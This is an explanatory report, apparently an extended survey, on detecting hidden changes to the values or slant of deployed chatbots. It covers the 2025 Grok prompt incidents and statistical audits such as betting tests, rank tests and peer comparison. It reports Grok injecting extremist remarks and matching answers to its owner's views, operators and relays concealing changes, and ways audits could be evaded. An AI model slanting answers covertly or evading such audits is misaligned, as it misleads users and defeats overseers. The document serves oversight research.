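# Detecting hidden value or bias changes in deployed language models: references, tests and who could set a standard

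## What counts as a hidden modification, and what it can be compared with

A hidden modification is a change to any part of a deployed language model system that shifts the values or slant of its answers and that the operator does not disclose to users. Slant means a systematic tendency to favour one side, person, company or state. Hundreds of millions of people bring political questions to chatbots, as Timoneda notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), and an operator can alter how a chatbot answers within minutes without having to tell anyone. Outsiders mostly look for hidden modifications by putting many questions to a system and comparing the answers with a reference, and their choice of reference determines what they can conclude. The reference may be an older version of the system, a rival product or some idea of what a fair answer would be.

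### The Grok incidents of 2025

Several well-documented cases concern Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that also replies publicly to users on his social network X. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and asked to see its reasoning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the reasoning mentioned an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee and said the company had reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out.

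The second case was easier to notice. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed the Grok bot's system prompt on X, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. For hours, the bot answered questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, echoing views that Musk had shared. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got similar remarks. In the Associated Press report that Newsday (2025) carried, Golbeck said the change was noticeable because chatbot answers normally vary, but these made nearly identical points whatever the question.

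xAI's explanation came nearly two days after the change. The company spoke of an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that someone had got round its review process. It did not name the employee or print the instruction. The wording that circulated came from Grok itself, which is poor evidence, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out, because chatbots make things up. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from editing them without review. It also promised a monitoring team on duty around the clock, according to WSVN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted 'white genocide' mentions*.

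The new arrangement failed its first serious test over the 4 July weekend, when xAI added lines to the published prompt. They told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. Users complained of a tilt to the right. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, that the new lines were probably the cause. He could identify them because the prompt was public.

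At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated some code upstream of the bot, and the update brought in old instructions that the company had meant to retire. The next day Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The update ran for 16 hours before xAI took the bot down. To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, which means removing parts and checking whether the behaviour stops. They attributed the behaviour to three instructions: that Grok was not afraid to offend the politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human". According to xAI, whose account is quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the bot ended up amplifying extremism already in the thread.

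Readers of xAI's public repository could not have found the line about offending the politically correct. The programmer Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for it in the history of the published prompts, and it was not there. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the published prompts could differ from the prompts in use. When the company apologised at the end of that week, it said it had already removed the old code. It also edited the published prompt. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on 9 July, added a milder version on 12 July, and on 15 July added a rule that answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

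People noticed these changes because they were clumsy. If an instruction had shifted Grok's answers only slightly, on a few topics, users would have had no obviously strange answer to screenshot.

### Where a slant can enter

A language model does not hold one stored answer to each question. Given some text, it computes a score z for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

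P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here w is the token in question and the sum runs over all tokens v. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce a different answer each time. Strictly speaking, a system has a range of possible answers, each with a probability.

A slant can consist only of a change in those probabilities. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) gives the example of a question about regulation, which a model may answer by focusing on consumer protection or on compliance costs. If the tokens that open the two framings start out equally likely, adding 1 to the score of the first raises its probability from 50 to about 73 percent. Both framings remain possible and each answer is defensible on its own, so the change can be seen only by collecting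 many answers.

Camargo distinguishes the model from the deployed system, which is everything that produces the answer a user sees. Slant can enter at any layer of that system, starting with the training data. In pre-training, a developer sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, by having it predict the next token across large collections of text, and leanings in that text can carry over to the model. Musk complained on 12 July 2025 that he had spent hours on the system prompt without success because too much "garbage" was coming in "at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025).

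Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example prompts paired with good responses, and a thousand pairs can be enough. People then rank several answers to the same prompt, typically four to nine, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer those people prefer. Timoneda points out that whoever writes the ranking guidelines has to decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. Value judgements therefore enter at this stage even if nobody intends them to.

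Hidden instructions, chiefly the system prompt, take precedence over what the user types. An operator can rewrite them as ordinary text, with immediate effect and no retraining. Retrieval is the step in which the system fetches web pages or posts and adds them to the model's input. For example, in July 2025, when users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and matched its answer to their views, as xAI acknowledged in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted. xAI patched the prompt and said that a fix to the underlying model was coming, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). So the tendency seems to have come from the weights, while the content came from the search results and the first fix was made in the instructions.

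Closer to the output, software can add a term to the token scores, as in the regulation example, or alter the model's internal activations while it runs. Neither method changes the weights or adds text to the prompt that a user could extract. Some developers already adjust token probabilities to watermark machine-written text, so the technique works at scale, but Camargo offers no evidence that a major provider uses it for political or commercial ends. Sampling settings, which control how the software draws from the probabilities, apply at the same stage. Finally, a classifier can filter out a question before the model receives it, and another program can change or withhold the answer afterwards. Users see only the resulting text, and Camargo proves that no one can tell from the text alone which layer is responsible.

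### Drift, policy and inheritance

A hidden modification is a change that shifts the slant of a model's answers and that the operator does not disclose. A slant that the model has had since its release because of the text it learned from is not a modification, however strong it is.

A disclosed policy does not count as a hidden modification. The lines that xAI added over the July weekend may well have tilted Grok's answers, but anybody could read them. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's "constitution", which set out how each developer's models should behave, are also disclosed policy. Disclosure can be partial, though. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covered eight developers and found that, as of November that year, only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading products. Anthropic published the prompts for its website and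 mobile apps but left out the descriptions of the model's tools. A new version number discloses even less, because users can tell from it that something has changed but not that the change extends to, say, abortion.

Accidental drift is a change in behaviour that nobody intended. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. It describes a loss of quality and does not suggest that the bugs favoured anybody, so this was drift and not a hidden modification. The Grok update of 7 July is harder to classify. By xAI's account it was an accident, but it meets all three parts of the definition because it restored instructions written to shape the bot's manner, it changed the answers a great deal, and users had no notice of it. Intent matters for blame, but outsiders can rarely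 observe it, so a test that required proof of intent would almost never flag anything.

### Three questions and their references

People who say a chatbot "is biased now" may mean that it has changed, that it differs from other chatbots, or that it is slanted. These are separate claims. Suppose auditors score every answer on a left–right scale and write m for a system's average score and n for the score of a neutral answer.

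| Question | Reference | Quantity to estimate | Neutral baseline needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the system changed? | An earlier or certified version of it, or published weights | m(now) − m(before) | No |
| Does it differ from others? | Models from other developers | m(now) − m(others) | No |
| Is it slanted? | A definition of neutrality | m(now) − n | Yes |

The neutral point n appears only in the last row. Two auditors who disagree about where the fair middle lies will therefore still get the same figures for the first two rows, provided they use the same questions and scale and agree on which direction is left. A neutral baseline is a reference that its users claim is free of slant, so they count any distance from it as bias. For contested values, nobody has a neutral baseline that all sides accept.

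A *New York Times* investigation of Grok in 2025 shows how easily questions about change, difference and neutrality can be confused. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok under the successive system prompts that xAI had used. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, particularly those on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). These results measure change in Grok over time. The reporters also measured difference between products by testing a version sold to businesses without those instructions, and found its answers similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder's *New York Times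 says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* called the business version "much more neutral", but the comparison cannot support that, because products can agree with one another and all lean the same way. Timoneda cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which 25 of 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quarter of one popular political questionnaire.

Researchers also use the word "neutral" loosely. In *Don't Change My View* (2025), Kröger and Barkett used the prompt that xAI had deployed with Grok 4 as their "neutral baseline". That prompt works well as a starting point for measuring change, as any fixed earlier state would, but it gives no reason to think that Grok 4 was neutral to begin with. Arbabi and Kerschbaum are more careful in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026). They compare a target model with models from other developers and state that they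 do not assume those other models are unbiased or correct. They applied this method to DeepSeek's answers on China.

A developer's declared policy can also be a reference, since auditors can check whether a system does what its maker has promised. They can do this without defining the political centre if the promise is specific, such as treating users of both parties alike, but a promise simply to be neutral again leaves them without a baseline.

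The reference for change is the least controversial of these and the easiest to lose. Timoneda could compare Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 on abortion only because of conversations saved in February 2026; by the time of the main study, nobody could query Grok 3 any more. On a scale from 0 (most anti-abortion) to 10, Grok 3's answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3 gave them between 3.9 and 4.7, while still accommodating conservatives. Yet with refusals counted as the midpoint, the overall averages were almost the same, at 5.10 and 4.72. An m calculated over all users can therefore stay the same while the treatment of particular users changes a good deal. The *Times* rebuilt lost versions from old prompts, but nobody could use published prompts to rebuild the version that ran for 16 hours on 7 and 8 July, because the lines that xAI blamed were never in the published history.

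### Testing from the outside

Golbeck's dog-show photograph was a small black-box test. Black-box access means being able to send questions and read answers without seeing the weights, the instructions or the code, and journalists and academics seldom have more. It also matters whether they use a developer's consumer app or its API, a connection for other people's software, because the two can carry different instructions. Anthropic's published prompts do not apply to its API, and the business version of Grok lacked the directions given to the public bot. An auditor who queries the API because it is easy to automate may be testing a system that the public never uses.

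Audits produce more text than people can read, so some use judge models, which are language models that score other models' answers, usually against a written scale for qualities such as evasiveness, refusal or framing. In Timoneda's study of 7,500 conversations, two judge models from different developers scored the answers, with human coding as a check. Judges can score the same answer differently on a second pass, and small changes in their instructions can shift the scores. They may also favour text from their own model family, which is why Arbabi and Kerschbaum excluded their judges from the group of models they compared. If a judge places every answer one point too far to the left, the error cancels in a before-and-after comparison but distorts a measurement of the model's slant. The error cancels only if the judge stays the same throughout, and judge models are often deployed systems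 that their developers can change.

Finally, answers vary by chance, so two batches from an unmodified system will never match exactly. The false alarm rate is the share of unmodified systems that a test wrongly flags. Arbabi and Kerschbaum use the common significance level of 0.05, which accepts a false alarm in about one of every twenty comparisons of unmodified systems. That is tolerable for a single study, but a watchdog that ran such a test on an unmodified chatbot every day would get about 18 false alarms a year. If it tested 41 independent questions separately, it would have an 88 percent chance of at least one false alarm on the first day. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the test then misses small changes unless the auditor collects many more answers. Informal monitoring has the same problem, but without a known false alarm rate. When Claude's answers began to degrade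 in early August 2025, Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month.

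## Testing a model against its own earlier version or published weights

A change test is a statistical test of whether a deployed system still answers as an earlier or certified version did. The auditor needs either a trustworthy record of how the system used to answer or a copy of the model that is supposed to be running. Published tests differ mainly in what they compare. Some compare the probability of a single token, others answers to obscure factual questions, and others whole replies on political topics, so one test can miss a change that another catches.

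### How a change test works

The auditor puts a fixed set of prompts to the reference version and stores the answers, then later puts the same prompts to the live system under the same settings. Because text is hard to compare directly, a scoring rule turns each answer into a number, such as how favourable it is to a given party on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor then estimates how often a difference at least as large as the one observed between the two sets of scores would arise if both came from the same distribution.

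A permutation test can check whether a system's answers have changed, and it makes very few assumptions. Suppose that 50 of 100 stored answers favoured a carbon tax and that 70 of 100 new answers do. If the system has not changed, the labels "old" and "new" are interchangeable, so the auditor can pool the 200 answers, split them at random into two groups of 100, record the gap between the groups in the number favouring the tax, and repeat this thousands of times. A gap of 20 or more appears in about 6 of every 1,000 shuffles, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the auditor concludes that the system has changed. A p-value above the threshold would not show that the system is the same, because the auditor may have collected too few answers to detect a change.

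Using the same settings matters because a model's measured behaviour can depend heavily on whether it reasons before answering. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which a known share was subtly harmful. He then measured how often the model turned down chances to gain resources or influence that its task did not require. With step-by-step reasoning on, which is the default, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice turned them down only 1.2 percentage points less often than one trained on correct advice alone, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a fall of 30.4 points. An auditor who tested only the default setting would have passed this model, and one who compared a reasoning run with a non-reasoning run could mistake the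 effect of the setting for a change to the model. Kaplan did not measure political slant, so it remains open whether reasoning can also hide a change in slant.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose an operator rewrites the hidden instructions so that the share of answers favourable to some policy rises from 50 to 55 percent. For a simple comparison of two shares, p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed from each version is roughly

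n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent false alarm rate, counting shifts in either direction. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, which is the chance of catching the shift if it is real. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.55, n is about 1,560 answers per version. Kaplan states the same rule in terms of standard errors, with 2.8 as the smallest drift that a test can reliably detect.

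The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many answers, or about 6,270 per version. Detecting the original shift with 90 percent power takes about 2,090 per version.

The formula assumes independent answers. Rewording one question six ways does not give six independent pieces of evidence, since a model that leans one way on the first wording will probably lean the same way on the others. Kaplan therefore treated each of his 30 questions, with its six paraphrases, as a single unit. He also paired the two versions' answers to each prompt, which removes the variation between prompts. With this design he could detect shifts as small as about 3 points where the model gave the desired answer 95 percent of the time. Where its answers varied more, the smallest detectable shift was between 6.5 and 11 points.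 Answers to contested political questions may well vary this much.

To check the test, Kaplan compared two samples from the same model, which should differ only by chance. On the questions about self-interest, the test wrongly showed a difference in 2 of 40 such comparisons, the 5 percent expected by chance. He also found that the judge model that scored the answers contributed between 2 and 16 percent of the variability, and that the tested models' own randomness contributed most of the rest. An auditor would therefore gain more by spending money on extra questions than on a better judge.

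The choice of topics can matter more than either. If an operator shifts one topic in ten by 5 points, the average over all topics moves by only half a point. A plain comparison of averages would need about 157,000 answers per version to detect that shift, compared with about 1,560 on the affected topic alone. Kaplan had a similar problem in a preliminary run, where an overall score across seven dimensions of behaviour didn't change although two of the dimensions clearly had. Scoring every topic separately avoids this dilution, but each topic adds another chance of a false alarm.

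### Checking every day

An auditor has to test often to catch a change like the Grok edit of May 2025, but more tests produce more false alarms. If a daily test uses fresh answers each day and has a 5 percent false alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm within 100 days is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent.

One remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the days, which sets the daily threshold at 0.0005. The auditor then has to decide in advance how long to monitor, and detecting the shift from 50 to 55 percent takes more answers, about 3,720 per version per day.

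*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by accumulating the evidence in one running total. Its null hypothesis is that the distance between the old and new distributions of scores is at most ε, a tolerance the auditor chooses. If ε is 0, any change in the scored behaviour counts as a shift, while a larger ε allows small changes.

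The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. For each new prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the baseline version and one from the live system and scores both between 0 and 1. A small neural network φ, which has seen only the earlier pairs, bets on how the two sets of scores differ. The pair then multiplies the wealth by

[1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)] / e^ε

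The values of φ stay between −½ and ½, so the wealth can never fall below zero. If the system has changed by no more than ε, no way of betting makes the wealth grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor raises the alarm at 20, so the 5 percent limit on false alarms holds for the whole run, no matter how often the auditor looks or when the test stops.

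In a simplified case, ε is 0 and each pair multiplies the wealth by either 1.2 or 0.8. If the system has not changed, the two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is exactly 1. If a modification raises the probability of a multiplier of 1.2 to 60 percent, the wealth grows by about 2 percent per pair and reaches 20 after roughly 150 pairs.

Richter and colleagues used the test to detect changes in toxicity. They took three open models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma and Mistral), removed their safety training by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. The prompts came from a public collection of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic text, and Perspective API, an automated toxicity rater, scored the replies. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected a change even in the Llama versions closest to the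 original in almost 80 percent of runs. It needed fewer samples, often a few hundred, for versions further from the original. On unmodified models, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent with up to 4,000 samples.

The researchers also repeated a conventional test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, after every batch of answers. For two of the three models, it gave false alarms in 8.3 percent of runs (2 of 24). The betting test gave false alarms in 4.2 percent of runs (1 of 24) for one of those models and in none for the other. With so few runs, the betting test's mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust it than this comparison.

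Choosing the tolerance, ε, is a judgement about which changes matter. For toxicity, Richter and colleagues set it at 0.0038, the distance Llama 3's scores moved when they altered only its sampling settings. They then trained the model on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation and mathematics. The test flagged all five resulting models, one of which was more toxic than a Llama model deliberately trained to refuse less.

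For translation, the tolerance was instead the gap produced by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. The test distinguished Llama 3 8B from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly every run after 100 samples. With larger versions of both models, the worked examples made a much bigger difference, which raised the tolerance, and the test found no difference above it in ten runs of up to 600 samples. A high tolerance can therefore hide a real difference between two models.

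To test for slant with this method, an auditor would replace the toxicity score with a political one. Richter and colleagues name bias among the behaviours the method could cover, but they did not test for it. Because the test compares whole distributions, it could catch a change like the one between Timoneda's two Grok versions, which barely moved the average score on abortion.

Two practical difficulties follow from the formula. Each pair uses up a reference answer, so an auditor who can no longer query the old version has a limited number of pairs. And when ε is above zero, every pair divides the wealth by e^ε whether or not anything has changed. At a tolerance of 0.0038, 1,000 pairs without any bets would shrink the wealth from 1 to about 0.02, and it would then have to grow about 900-fold to raise the alarm. The auditor can start again from 1, but each restart carries its own 5 percent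 risk of a false alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of running evidence to monitor single services continuously.

### Comparing a service with the model it claims to run

Some developers publish their models' weights, and many companies sell access to those models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an authentic copy and compare its answers with the service's. Researchers call this a model equality test. The auditor can generate as many reference answers as needed, on any topic and at any time, without a snapshot saved before the change.

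Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one live answer per prompt. They send each of 100 prompts to the service once and to their own copy of the model 100 times. To score an answer, they find each token's position in their copy's list of likely next tokens and average the logarithms of those positions. Then they rank the live answer's score among the 100 reference scores. If the service runs the same model, the live answer is equally likely to take any rank, so the ranks spread evenly over the 100 prompts. If live answers keep ranking near one end, the models differ. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of evenness, converts the ranks into a p-value.

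The prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations, so a dishonest host would find it hard to recognise an audit and send its prompts to the genuine model. A host could also use the altered model for only some of the traffic. Zhu and colleagues therefore measured the detection rate at every share from 0 to 100 percent and summarised the results in one score, where 1 would be perfect.

When a host secretly added one of three "jailbreak" prompts, which tell a model to ignore its rules, the score was between 0.86 and 0.90. When the host compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to save money, the score was between 0.39 and 0.64. The test barely detected compression to 8 bits, with a score of 0.13 or less. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

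The jailbreak result is the closest of these to a hidden political instruction, but jailbreak prompts change a model's manner drastically. An instruction to subtly favour one side would be harder to detect. The researchers also cut off every answer after 30 tokens, about two sentences, so they could have missed a slant that appeared later in a reply.

On live services, the test flagged two commercial hosts of a small Llama model in 96 and 99 percent of trials. It also flagged authentic models run on a different graphics card in 6 to 9 percent of trials, slightly more than it should. An older test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, which compares answers character by character, flagged one host of a Mistral model in every trial. Zhu and colleagues traced this to the host dropping a space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, the rate fell to 21 percent.

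Most leading commercial models have no published weights, but the developer's official service can be used as the reference instead. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used official services to check relays, which are companies that resell access to other firms' models and can save money by secretly supplying a cheaper one. Its knowledge-boundary method uses questions about obscure facts at the limit of a model's knowledge. GPT-5.4, for example, gives 126 °C as the boiling point of the silicon compound hexamethyldisilazane. Other models often give different figures for such questions. Wrong answers are just as useful, provided that the model gives them consistently.

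The auditor has the official model propose questions of this kind, keeps those the model answers consistently, and asks them again to measure how often its answers change. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers changed on 1.3 percent of 224 questions. Allowing for the uncertainty in that figure, the auditor sets a ceiling of about 4.4 percent and flags a relay if its answers differ from the official ones significantly more often than that. One relay that advertised this model gave answers that differed from the official ones 43.8 percent of the time.

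In controlled trials with 16 commercial services, the method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was in the same or a lower price tier. It raised no false alarms when Fang and colleagues retested the 16 genuine services, or in 28 further retests in September 2026, though zero in 44 is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 6.6 percent. They then tested 28 services on six relay platforms and flagged seven, six of which were sold as Claude models. They treat a flag as a sign that the answers do not fit the official model, and would want independent evidence before saying why. An audit costs about $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tried.

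However, the method has a serious gap in detecting slant. Fang and colleagues built it to ignore differences in system prompts, because an honest reseller may add its own. In one experiment they varied role instructions, sampling temperature and retrieved documents, and the method still detected all 60 substitutions and flagged none of the 30 genuine cases. A relay that supplied the real model with an added instruction to praise a government would very probably pass, because the instruction wouldn't change the model's answers about boiling points.

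### Any change, or a change in values

Tests at the opposite extreme react to almost any change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return. Some services also report the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate a little between requests, so the test averages them over repeated requests and uses a permutation test to compare the averages from two periods. On small open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two older methods the researchers tried.

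The researchers monitored 189 live services from ten providers in this way for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. One of the 37 was in Grok 4. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot show what any of these changes were, and it may not distinguish a new graphics card from a new political instruction.

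It also works only where a service reports probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, 23 percent of the reachable services did. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), by several of the same researchers, presents a method that needs only the text of the reply. It searches for prompts at which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, because even a tiny change in the model can then change which one it produces. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that relies on text alone.

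Neither method needs prompts about politics, but without them a test can miss changes that affect only political questions. If an operator adds a filter or a retrieval step that acts only on questions about an election, for example, the reply to the prompt "x" stays the same.

In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett come closer to measuring ideology. They adapted a test by Levin and colleagues for checking whether two services use the same system prompt. For each topic, they wrote five open-ended questions with the help of GPT-4o, for example on the government's role in reducing economic inequality. They collected one set of answers before a change of system prompt and another after it, and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then averaged the embeddings in each set, measured how closely the two averages pointed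 in the same direction, and shuffled old and new answers within each question to see how much difference chance would produce.

Their modified prompts gave the model a religious outlook or sympathy for a conspiracy theory. The conspiracy prompts told it to let the belief influence its answers without mentioning it, and none of the five test questions was about the theory. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, the test caught 444 of 454 modified cases and wrongly flagged 5 of 196 unmodified ones. For Grok 4, the researchers rewrote xAI's long published prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The test classified all 50 Grok 4 cases correctly, although every modified case used that one rewrite.

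These are strong results for a test with five questions, but they do not show that the test detects ideology specifically. In the unmodified cases the system prompts were identical, so the experiment never tested a harmless change to the prompt. Levin and colleagues had already found that typing errors in a system prompt can set off the original test. An alarm therefore shows that answers to political questions have changed, perhaps only in length or tone, but does not show the direction of the change. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge this sensitivity and suggest estimating which parties' positions the answers resemble. They tested only changes to the system prompt, not fine-tuning or retrieval.

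| Test | Reference | What it compares | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues | Earlier replies from the same service | Probabilities of one token | Something changed, possibly only the hardware |
| Zhu and colleagues | Published weights | Ranks of whole answers | The service does not behave like the stated model |
| Fang and colleagues | The developer's official service | Answers to obscure factual questions | The service may be running another model |
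| *Don't Change My View* | Earlier answers from the same service | Average embedding of answers on a topic | Answers on that topic changed in some way |
| Richter and colleagues | An earlier or certified version | Distribution of a chosen score | The scored behaviour changed by more than the tolerance |

Richter and colleagues' design is the only one of the five that can test values directly, because the auditor chooses the score. If the score runs from politically left to right, the scores that triggered an alarm also show which way the answers moved. The cheaper tests are still useful as a first stage. Chauvin and colleagues propose running theirs continuously and starting a fuller investigation when it raises an alarm. An auditor who did this would still need to schedule some political tests to catch changes that don't affect the cheaper test's results.

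### Where change tests fall short

Every test for change needs a reference saved before the modification. This is easy with published weights, but they leave out the deployed system's operator prompt, retrieval and filters. For a closed product, the auditor has to save answers in advance and so has to guess which topics will matter. Someone who had saved only Grok's answers on taxes and abortion in April 2025 would have had nothing to compare with its remarks about South Africa in May.

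The reference can also change without anybody noticing. Fang and colleagues retested 11 official services after 179 days and found that answers from one, GLM-5, now differed from its stored answers 16.5 percent of the time, up from 4.2 percent. An auditor still using the old answers could have wrongly accused an honest reseller. Attestation, cryptographic evidence of which model and configuration are running, would solve part of this problem.

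Ordinary updates also trigger alarms. The 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues found amount to 0.86 per service per year, so an auditor who watched 100 services with their method could expect about 86 alarms a year from real changes, perhaps none of which would concern values. A tolerance reduces the number, and requiring providers to announce updates, as the seven-day notice duty in US contracts does, would help auditors match alarms to known events. The auditor would still need a political score to tell whether an announced update had also changed the model's politics.

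An operator who knows the prompts can try to evade the test by recognising them and returning the old answers. Fresh prompts that resemble ordinary traffic make this harder, so Zhu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both put a lot of work into their prompts. Zhu and colleagues have not tried their test against an operator who knows exactly how it works. Rare triggers are a related problem. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed for behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions, which would include a slant confined to one candidate's name in one language.

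A change test cannot detect a bias that was there from the start. If the certified version of a model already favoured its developer's government, a live system with the same bias will pass, and the test would flag an update that removed it.

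## Comparing a model with models from other developers

An auditor who has no earlier version of a model can measure how far its answers differ from those of other developers' models. This peer comparison needs no saved answers, so it can be used on a product that nobody has tested before, and it can detect a slant that the model has had since its release. However, the result depends on which models the auditor chooses for comparison, and the method can't detect a slant that all the models share.

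### Choosing a target, peers and a topic

Arbabi and Kerschbaum designed their framework to find proprietary alignment, their term for constraints that a provider imposes on a model to serve the provider's own objectives. Nobody can define the correct answer to every question about, for example, Meta's record on censorship, but a constraint that protects Meta should be absent from other companies' models. A constrained model should therefore differ from the others on the topics that matter to its provider.

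The auditor first chooses a target, usually a system that journalists or users have already accused of bias, and peer models to compare it with. The peers should come from different developers and differ in architecture and training, so that they are less likely to share a policy. They must also answer the same prompts under the same conditions. The auditor then picks a topic on which the target's provider may have an interest to protect. The framework can therefore confirm a suspected slant, but it cannot search for slants that nobody suspects.

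In the published studies, GPT-4o proposed sensitive topics within each area and then wrote open-ended questions about them, some neutrally worded and others leading.

### Two measures of distance

The cheaper measure compares the embeddings of the answers. For a single question i, the target's distance from its peers is

δ(i) = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ_{k≠T} [1 − cos(e(T, i), e(k, i))]

and its overall score is the average over all the questions:

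D_embed(T) = (1 / N) × Σ_i δ(i)

Here T is the target, k is each peer in turn, K is the number of models including the target, N is the number of questions, and e(k, i) is the embedding of model k's answer to question i. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings, written cos, is 1 when they point in the same direction, so identical answers have a distance of 0. The main embedding model, INSTRUCTOR, also takes a description of the topic, which is meant to give differences on that topic more weight. Three other embedding models led to the same conclusions.

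An embedding distance shows that answers differ but not how. The other measure therefore relies on a judge model, which scores each answer for evasiveness, refusal and one-sided framing:

d(i) = s(T, i) − median_{k≠T} s(k, i)

D_judge(T) = median_i d(i)

The judge's score for model k's answer to question i is s(k, i), and d(i) is the target's deviation from the median score of its peers. On the ten-point version of the scale, 1 is a neutral, factual answer, 4 is soft evasion, 8 is propaganda and 10 is full censorship or refusal. If the target scores 8 on a question and four peers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the peers' median is 2 and d(i) is 6. Arbabi and Kerschbaum use medians because the steps on the scale are not equal.

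*Relative Bias* (2025), an earlier form of the framework, compared the target with its peers' mean and ignored the sign of the difference, so a model that answered more openly than its peers would look as suspicious as one that evaded more. Restoring the sign means that only deviations towards evasion and propaganda count against the target.

The auditor runs a separate one-sided significance test for each measure. For embeddings, Welch's t-test divides the gap between the target's mean distance and the peers' mean distance by its standard error. For the judge's scores, the auditor uses a bootstrap, which draws N questions at random from the original N, allowing repeats, and recalculates how far the target's median deviation exceeds that of the peers. The p-value is the share of 20,000 such draws in which the target's median deviation does not exceed that of the peers.

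### Results on China, the United States and Meta

Arbabi and Kerschbaum put their questions to eight systems. Four were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Cohere Command R+, Jamba 1.5 Large and Mistral Large. Two were versions of DeepSeek-R1, one from DeepSeek's own service and one from Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock. The last two were versions of Llama 4, Meta's chatbot Meta AI and Llama 4 Maverick on Bedrock. The judges were GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, whose developers had no model among the eight.

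| Topic | Questions | Target | Target's mean distance | Peers' mean distance | Gap in judge score (GPT-5.2, Gemini) |
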